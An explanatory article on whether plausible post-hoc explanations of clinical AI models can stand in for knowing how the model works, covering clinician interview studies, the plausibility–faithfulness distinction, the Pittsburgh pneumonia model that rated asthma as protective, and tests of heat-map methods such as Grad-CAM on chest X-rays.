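# Explanations of black-box clinical models: can a plausible explanation replace knowing how the model works?

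## What clinicians ask of a model, and what an explanation can show

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight or whether a scan contains a tumour. Many of these models are neural networks, programs that learn from past cases by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. A person could read every weight and still not understand how the model turned a particular patient's record into a risk score. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output nobody can follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps the workings secret. A model's mechanism is the computation that turns its input into its output, as distinct from a biological mechanism, which is the way a disease or drug acts in the body. An interpretable model, such as a short list of weighted rules, is simple enough that its own structure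 is the explanation.

Clinicians who have to act on a black-box model's output often want a reason for it. The usual way to provide one is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure or text accounts for a prediction after it is made. The explanation may be a written paragraph or an attribution, which scores how much each input feature or image region contributed to the prediction. An attribution drawn over an image is called a heat map or saliency map. Language models can provide something similar themselves by writing a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before or with an answer. The written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

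Whether a convincing explanation of this sort can do the work of knowing the mechanism depends partly on what clinicians want it for.

### What clinicians said

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each heard a scenario in which the model's output conflicts with the clinician's judgment. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency scenario, a patient who looks well gets a high acuity score.

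The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify a decision to patients and colleagues. All of them wanted to know which clinically relevant features the model used, and they wanted those features to match evidence-based practice. Checking the features against medical evidence doesn't show whether they drove the model's prediction. An explanation can list features that doctors have good reason to consider and still be wrong about which ones the model used.

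Good average accuracy was not enough for the ten clinicians. They would keep using a tool if it stayed accurate for their own patients, and they would accept a model's weak spots if someone could explain them. One senior emergency clinician said of a model that departs from protocol for unknown reasons, "we are going to be nervous." More worryingly, a senior clinician remarked that people assume anything on a computer has already been worked out by somebody. The ten were a convenience sample, already familiar with machine learning, and may have asked sharper questions than most of their colleagues would.

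Clinicians asked for much the same things in more recent interviews. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They valued clear, plausible and actionable explanations, above all for complex or unfamiliar patients. The participants worked through a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each warning. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one list because it "fits with my ground truth." Another senior doctor said a plausible explanation would force a rethink. Twelve of the fourteen participants linked trust to agreement with their own way of thinking about the patient.

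Six of them, though, trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and the group did not much mind when two explanation methods disagreed, as long as the alert was right. The alert was always right in this exercise because Rahman and colleagues had picked cases the model had predicted correctly. The interviews therefore don't show how the same people would respond to a false alarm that came with a persuasive explanation.

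*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. It suggests that the simplicity developers like in feature scores may also make the scores hard to believe. The interviewees also worried about taking responsibility for a decision, even when they trusted the AI enough to use it.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a working system, AICare, with 16 clinicians in China, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics. For each patient, AICare shows a curve of risk over time, a ranked list of the features that most influenced the prediction, and a short summary written by a language model. The nephrology staff estimated whether patients with end-stage kidney disease would die within a year, and the obstetric staff estimated the risk of premature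 birth. Each clinician assessed five cases with AICare and five without it. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong.

Some disagreements were productive. A kidney doctor who usually watches albumin and potassium noticed that AICare gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this had opened up her thinking, and that such a discrepancy would lead her to consult the literature. But one chief physician lost trust when the system prioritized cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, where conventional knowledge would not. Another saw the system flag digestive disease in a patient whose record had a zero in that field, and said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

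Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians learn from a disagreement with the AI only when its rationale is clinically plausible. The evidence is weaker than their wording suggests, because it comes from interviews with nine of the participants, and the study measured confidence, accuracy, workload and trust, but not learning. If a doctor finds cystatin C implausible as a rationale, that doesn't show whether she is catching a mistake or rejecting a real signal.

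The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant change. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers could compare it for only eight of the nephrology staff, and with so few people a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.619). We therefore can't tell whether the added confidence was justified, or whether AICare improved confidence calibration, the agreement between how sure people are and how often they are right.

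### Convincing, and true of the model

In all of these studies, the clinicians were reacting to how good a reason looked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, that this is only one of two properties an explanation can have, and that researchers keep confusing the two.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. In medicine, that often depends on how well the explanation agrees with medical knowledge. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, measures this agreement by how much a heat map overlaps the known position of a lesion. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used to reach its output. Some papers, including *Evaluating Explainability*, call this fidelity.

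A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but testing its faithfulness requires intervening on the model or its input. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An ablation test removes or changes part of the model or input to see whether the output changes. If the stated reason for a high risk score is low blood pressure, then putting a normal blood pressure into the record should lower the score. If it doesn't, heart rate or some other feature may be carrying the same information, so a single test is rarely conclusive. Another check scrambles the model's learned weights and generates the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it never depended on what the model had learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the same two definitions and also holds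 that testing faithfulness requires this kind of intervention rather than a reader's opinion.

Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask of an explanation. Explanations simplify, so they lose information, and a determined critic will always find some input where one goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. They argue that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be checked too.

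Clinicians can prefer an explanation that has very little to do with how the model works. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 US clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for the predictions of a model that uses admission notes to predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital. The favourite, ranked first by 15 of them, was written by GPT-4, a language model that had played no part in the prediction. GPT-4 was given the note and the predicted outcome, and wrote reasons for and against that outcome. No clinician gave first place to the highlights that came from the predictive model itself. These marked the words with the highest attention weights, internal numbers that govern how strongly the network draws on each word, and they sometimes landed on "of" and "with." When Hou and Wang sorted the clinicians' comments into themes,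 "explanation is accurate" meant that the explanation agreed with the clinicians' expectations.

The highlights are not necessarily truer than GPT-4's reasons, because other researchers have also questioned whether attention weights are faithful to the model. The clinicians chose the explanation that read best, but they couldn't tell from what they were shown whether it was also right about the model.

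### Four combinations

An explanation can have either property without the other, which gives four cases.

The ideal explanation is both plausible and faithful. For example, a heat map highlights the lesion on a mammogram, and when someone erases the lesion from the image, the model no longer detects one. The radiologist then knows that the model's output depended on the lesion, as it should.

At the other extreme, the explanation is both implausible and unfaithful: the model responded to the lesion, but the heat map highlights healthy tissue. Some heat-map methods are more prone to this than others. Lago and colleagues tested two of them on a lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, was more plausible and more faithful than Eigen CAM, which summarises the dominant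 patterns in the network's internal activity. The ranking may not hold for other models, since the study used only one detector and synthetic images. A heat map that fails in this way could lead clinicians to reject a decent model, but it is unlikely to give them false confidence because it looks wrong.

An implausible but faithful explanation looks as bad as an unfaithful one, but it is very useful. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this information scores very low on plausibility, because the information has nothing to do with the tumour, but it is correct about the classifier. It reveals a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A developer can then repair the model, or a hospital can decline to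 buy it. However, a clinician sees only a bright patch in an irrelevant part of the image, as with the bad heat map on healthy tissue. Finding out whether the classifier or the heat map is at fault requires an ablation test.

Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. If the same classifier came with a text generator, the generator might write under each positive result that the image shows an irregular mass with poorly defined edges. The patient may have such a mass, and the sentence may be sound radiology, even though the classifier did not use the mass to reach its result. Staff would have no reason to look further until the software moved to a hospital that prints its patient information differently, and by then they would have read several hundred plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will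 reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the "worst-case scenario." Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade whether or not the model is correct.

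### What "makes sense" can mean

A clinician who says that a recommendation makes sense may be answering any of three questions. For example, a model might assign a dialysis patient a high risk of dying within a year, with falling albumin, a blood protein, as the stated reason.

The nephrologist can judge whether the model's conclusion is medically reasonable by examining the patient and reading the chart, and she may well agree with it for reasons that are not shown on the screen.

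Whether the stated reason is medically valid is a question about dialysis patients in general, so clinicians can check it against the research literature on albumin and survival.

To find out whether the albumin value is a reason for the model's score, someone has to change that value and see what happens to the score. Examining the patient or reading the literature can't show whether the model relied on it.

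A favorable answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a favorable answer to another. Falling albumin may be a valid warning sign in general but misleading in a patient whose level dropped because of a passing infection. The model may be right that a patient is dying even though the reason on the screen is nonsense. The prediction and the reason may both be medically sound even though the model based its score on something else entirely, such as how often the clinic ordered blood tests.

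Medical training prepares clinicians well to judge whether a conclusion is right and whether the reason given for it is valid. An explanation can help with both even if it misdescribes the model. A note that mentions albumin prompts the doctor to check the patient's albumin, which may be worth doing even if albumin played no part in the score. Whether the model actually used that reason matters more for later patients. If the score depends on albumin, the nephrologist can be wary of it when a patient's albumin is low for an unrelated reason, but if it depends on the number of blood tests, she will be wary of it for the wrong patients.

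Even an obvious error can be hard for a clinician to trace. In AICare, a language model writes the summary from the output of a separate risk model. The physician who stopped trusting the system had no way to tell whether the digestive disease that wasn't there appeared because the language model misread that output or because the risk model gave the empty field too much weight.

### More trust and better judgement

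One practical reply is that faithfulness hardly matters if clinicians make better decisions with explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. Their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its prediction. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, although a patient might be satisfied with better decisions alone.

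The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The familiar failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, but clinicians can also fail by overriding good advice.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of these is happening. In an invented example, a model gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. When a clinician rejects the advice, she decides the case alone and is right half the time, whether the advice was right or wrong.

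| What the clinician accepts | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct after rejecting advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all advice | 56 | 14 | 15 of 30 | 71 |
| 90% of all advice | 72 | 18 | 5 of 10 | 77 |
| 90% of right advice, 50% of wrong advice | 72 | 10 | 9 of 18 | 81 |

If the clinician goes from accepting 70% of the advice to accepting 90%, regardless of its quality, she makes six more correct decisions per 100 cases but is no better at telling good advice from bad. She also follows four more pieces of wrong advice. Her total improves because the model is right 80% of the time and she is right 50% of the time. If she accepts a share *r* of all advice, she gets 50 + 30*r* cases right, which reaches 80 when she accepts everything. An explanation that only made her more trusting would therefore look like a success.

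The same explanation does harm when the clinician is better. If she were right 90% of the time on her own, she would make 90 − 10*r* correct decisions out of 100, and raising her acceptance rate from 70% to 90% would reduce that number from 83 to 81.

With selective acceptance, however, the original clinician gains by accepting more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If she accepts a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, she gets 50 + 40*a* − 10*b* cases right. In the bottom row of the table she accepts 82 pieces of advice and gets 81 cases right. Had she accepted 82 at random, she would have got about 75 right, so her judgement of the advice added about six correct decisions. A trial of explanations can detect this kind of gain only if it counts acceptances of right and wrong advice separately.

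## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. All 14,199 patients had stayed in one of 78 American hospitals in 1987 or 1988, and about 11% died there. Each record contained 46 findings, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

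One of the eight models was a set of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how two programs produced it. One program searched the training records for candidate rules, for example that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. The other chose the combination of rules whose mistakes carried the lowest penalty, counting a death among "low risk" patients as many times worse than a false alarm. When a death counted as 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which is about the 1% death rate that the project's doctors were prepared to accept.

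The rule learner also produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors knew pneumonia is dangerous for someone with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The rule was correct about the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept patients with asthma alive.

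Cooper and colleagues had data only on people in hospital, so they had to assume, as they stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. A trial that sent patients home at random would have avoided the assumption, but it would have been unethical.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which made them strong candidates for a clinical trial. They were small by today's standards (the one in the 1997 comparison had about 600 weights), but nobody could read off what a network had learned about asthma. The researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same patients. They could have dealt with asthma by removing that feature or retraining without those patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they were more worried about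 patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, which gives each feature a single weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

Caruana worked on the original project, and this account of its decision comes two decades later. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the features but don't print the rule. The pattern is easier to confirm, because Caruana's group trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients, and asthma lowered the predicted risk in that model too.

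### How much accuracy the team gave up

These papers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The table also includes a second dataset, from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). It has 2,287 patients, some of whom stayed at home, and the models predicted death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care.

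| Model | AUC for death (14,199 patients) | AUC for any dire outcome (2,287 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| If-then rules | not reported | 0.851 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | not tested |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | not tested |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | not tested |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | not tested |

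The neural network's figure for the larger dataset is approximate because Caruana and colleagues say only that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02. Their comparison on the smaller dataset probably overstates the network's lead, which they describe as wide. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that its method of selecting variables caused the drop. The rules came within about 0.01 of the network, a difference that could easily be chance.

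In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models on the larger dataset were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that distinguishing any other model's error rate from that of logistic regression would take at least 27,000 test cases, and in one comparison 2.6 million. The team therefore lost very little accuracy by choosing a model it could read.

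### A model made of curves

The additive models at the bottom of the table came from Caruana's group in 2015. A generalized additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. The group's version, called GA2M, also includes some pairs of features:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. GA2M fits the single curves first, then adds pairs that account for the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

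A clinician reads a curve by finding the patient's value along the bottom and the score above it. Positive scores raise the risk and negative scores lower it, and one point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more.

The scores below are invented, for a 45-year-old woman with asthma.

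| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 45 | −0.3 |
| 32 breaths a minute | +0.3 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.3 |
| Normal temperature | −0.2 |
| Age and breathing rate as a pair | +0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Total | −3.0 |

A total of −3.0 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. If the hospital sends home everyone below 5%, she goes home. Removing the asthma term means setting its score to zero for every patient. Her total then rises to −2.6 and her predicted risk to 6.9%, so the hospital admits her. The other scores don't change, and because each curve averages zero across the training patients, the model's average prediction stays about right.

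An expert could also redraw the asthma term so that it raises the risk. With a score of +0.4, the woman's risk would be 10%. The score would have to come from medical judgement, because the records don't show what happens to people with asthma and pneumonia who stay at home.

### Why the implausible rule was useful

The asthma rule and the heat map that highlights patient information on a mammogram both looked wrong but were faithful to their models. Unlike the heat map, the rule was part of the model itself, so a doctor who found it absurd had found a problem with using the model, without first having to check whether the explanation was at fault.

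If the neural network had gone into use with a text generator attached, the generator might have produced a sensible explanation of the woman's low score that cited her age, temperature and blood urea without mentioning asthma.

Ordinary accuracy testing would have missed the problem as well. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that predicted they would survive was usually right. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it still wouldn't be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

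### What a doctor can miss in a readable model

The asthma error was easy to spot because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in patients with pneumonia. A misleading term is harder to spot when it agrees with medical expectations. In the GA2M model, a high level of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, raises the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect. The model also gives a lower risk to patients whose level wasn't measured, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. If a hospital started testing everyone, a missing value would no longer be a sign that the patient had looked well to a doctor.

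Other terms are suspicious but not clearly wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, but they would investigate before removing either term. Doctors can see from the curve that a term needs checking, but not why it lowers the risk.

Features that tend to occur together cause a further difficulty, because the model can spread one effect across several of them. Many people with asthma wheeze, and the records include wheezing as a separate feature. The wheezing term may therefore include some of the benefit of intensive care, which would remain after an editor removed the asthma term. Retraining without asthma could make this worse, since the terms for related features could then absorb more of the effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding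 or removing features and retraining changes the other curves, and that it is "tempting to interpret them causally" even though they reflect only correlations.

The shape of the curves also depends on the fitting method. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might be an artefact. When the group fitted smoother curves to the same patients, much of this detail disappeared and accuracy fell towards that of logistic regression. Each age curve accurately describes how its own model uses age, but they can't both be exactly right about how risk changes with age.

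Someone editing a model can also remove a real effect. Caruana's group built a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In that model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. An editor who had just dealt with the asthma rule might delete this term because it also makes very sick people appear safe. Many of them are dialysis patients who come in once or twice a week, and this regular care keeps them from being readmitted. Unlike the intensive care in the pneumonia data, their dialysis will presumably continue whatever the model predicts, so the term is probably a fair guide. An editor could not distinguish the two cases from the curve alone.

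Whether a term belongs in the model also depends on what the model is used for. A hospital forecasting deaths among patients who will all receive the usual treatment should keep the asthma term, because it improves the forecast.

### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it, and that the reader doesn't know which cases those are. She also disputed that black boxes are generally more accurate, arguing that simpler models usually perform about as well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features, as medical records often do. She proposed that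 nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

The pneumonia and readmission results both support her view. On the readmission task, which had 3,956 features per patient, GA2M scored 0.783 and boosted trees, the best black box tested, scored 0.784.

The main objection concerns cases where the black box is better. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) discusses the ethicist Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. Small gains can matter a great deal at national scale. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following their neural network would cut admissions from 59% of pneumonia patients to 43% and save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments,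 without increasing dire outcomes among those sent home. But they compared the network with what doctors had done, not with the if-then rules, which were nearly as accurate and might have saved almost as much.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate model doesn't automatically make patients healthier, because doctors have to use its output and may ignore or misread a system they don't understand. A preference for accurate black boxes could then be the lethal prejudice. This is a reasonable point about adoption, but only studies of clinicians can settle how often it outweighs a real difference in accuracy. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also favours building interpretable models over explaining opaque ones or relying on their track record. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, recommend a simple model whenever possible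 but would decide case by case when it is less accurate. They add that developers can discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial, which is close to what happened in Pittsburgh.

Readable models can also be falsely reassuring. The Pittsburgh rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, and a patient's prediction could depend on a weighted vote among several of them. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues show the terms that matter most for each patient, but hardly anyone will check the rest. Even when a model is short, someone has to notice what is wrong with it. Researchers on the 1990s project noticed the asthma finding but missed those for chronic lung disease and chest pain, although their models were readable and both findings were in the data.

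Rudin's case is harder to make for images. A doctor can interpret a curve for blood pressure, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. As Cinà and colleagues point out, only patterns of pixels have meaning, and people have no direct access to the patterns that a network recognises. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, tried to address this in 2021 with a network that classifies breast masses on mammograms by comparing parts of the image with earlier cases. A radiologist can judge whether two masses look alike to her, but she can't interpret the learned features that the network uses to measure their similarity.

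## Heat maps over chest X-rays

Developers usually explain a network's reading of a chest X-ray with a heat map. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) report in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software use heat maps to show clinicians where a disease is.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most popular heat-map methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass many small filters over an image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and the last convolutional layer detects larger structures. The rest of the network turns the feature maps from that last layer into a score for each class, such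 as "pneumonia."

Grad-CAM explains the pneumonia score for one X-ray in five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every number in the last feature maps, which is how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
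4. Replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the image in colour.

In symbols, the weights and the heat map are:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Here *y* is the class score, *A*ᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is how many numbers each map contains. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

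In an invented example, a tiny network has two feature maps, A and B, each with four squares. The gradients for map A are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.5. Those for map B are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

| Square | Map A | Map B | 0.5 × A − 0.2 × B | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
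| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The enlarged heat map is brightest in the top left corner and fades towards the others. Real grids are only a little finer. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 by 14 grids, and when software stretches one over a typical X-ray, each square covers about 20,000 pixels.

### What a bright patch leaves out

A Grad-CAM map shows roughly which part of an image supported a class, but not which feature in that part mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing a photograph of a cat, where the map covers the cat but doesn't make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the network responded to an infection, a tube or overlapping ribs there.

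The fourth step also removes the evidence against a class. In the example, the bottom right square lowered the score more than any other, but on the finished map it looks the same as a square that made no difference.

Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, including one to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. It gave "boxer," the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. It also means that a well-placed map for pneumonia is no evidence that the network gave pneumonia a high probability.

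The Grad-CAM paper also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the model's score changed. Patches that mattered more tended to be brighter on the Grad-CAM map, but the rank correlation was only 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That was higher than the 0.220 of the best competing method tested, but a correlation this low is weak support for trusting any single map.

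Maps this rough can still expose a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the team tested this by adding female doctors and male nurses to the training data and retraining. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

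### Replacing the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that a heat-map method fails if its map barely changes when the network's learned weights are scrambled. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back towards the image, and generated the heat map again after each step.

They ran the test on a large classifier of everyday photographs and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradient maps, which rate each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the class score. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp, detailed maps by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies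 the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together for extra detail, also failed.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The method adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, then multiplies the total by the image. Multiplying by the image leaves its outline in the map whatever the gradients are, so a bird remained visible in one map after several blocks of the network had become random. Someone inspecting that map by eye would probably have passed it, but the order of its pixels, from most negative to most positive, lost its relation to the original almost immediately.

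Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of these labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as relevant. They point out that if a heat map stayed the same when the diagnoses for CT scans were assigned at random, it would explain nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

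The maps that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The ribs, the heart and often the disease all have edges on an X-ray. A radiologist who expects to see a tumour highlighted may therefore find its outline in a map that does not depend on the network. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, mention a survey in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly.

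Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern would pass too. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper describes a modified test on images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, and this test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that the network had learned to identify and looked different from the maps of a random network.

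*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original findings. For every method it covers that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized. The choice of images and how the maps are compared can both change a method's result, so a method that passes or fails on photographs of birds may not do the same on X-rays.

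### Eight methods on two lung diseases

Arun and colleagues, a team that included Adebayo, ran the randomization test on chest X-rays. They used 10,675 images for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and 14,863 for pneumonia. The datasets mark pneumothorax with exact outlines and pneumonia with boxes.

The team also measured how well eight kinds of heat map overlapped these marks. The overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the brightest pixels fall inside the marked area and cover most of it. For comparison, the researchers averaged all the outlines or boxes from the other images into a single map, which was the same for every patient and used no information from the patient's own X-ray.

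| Method | Better overlap than the average map | Passed randomization, pneumothorax | Passed randomization, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | yes | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |
| Plain gradients | no | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | no | no | no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no | no | yes |

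XRAI, which builds its map out of whole regions of the image, had the best overlap, at 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. The average map scored 0.142 and 0.465. Networks that the team trained specifically to locate the disease did better than any heat map, scoring 0.404 and 0.596. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network for showing where the disease is.

XRAI, the method with the best overlap, was thus one of only two that failed the randomization test on both diseases. It takes the boundaries of its regions from the image, so its maps probably look similar whatever the weights are. The weights still have some effect, because the maps overlapped the disease better when the network was trained than when its weights were random. By contrast, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, produced maps that overlapped the boxes on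 the pneumonia images better when the weights were random than when the network was trained.

Guided backpropagation passed here after failing in the 2018 study, while plain gradients, which passed in 2018, failed here on pneumothorax. The pass mark may partly explain these differences. Arun and colleagues required the randomized map to differ from the original at least as much as the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays differ from each other. Chest X-rays look alike, so a method that mostly traces their edges will produce similar maps for different patients, which makes its pass mark easy to reach.

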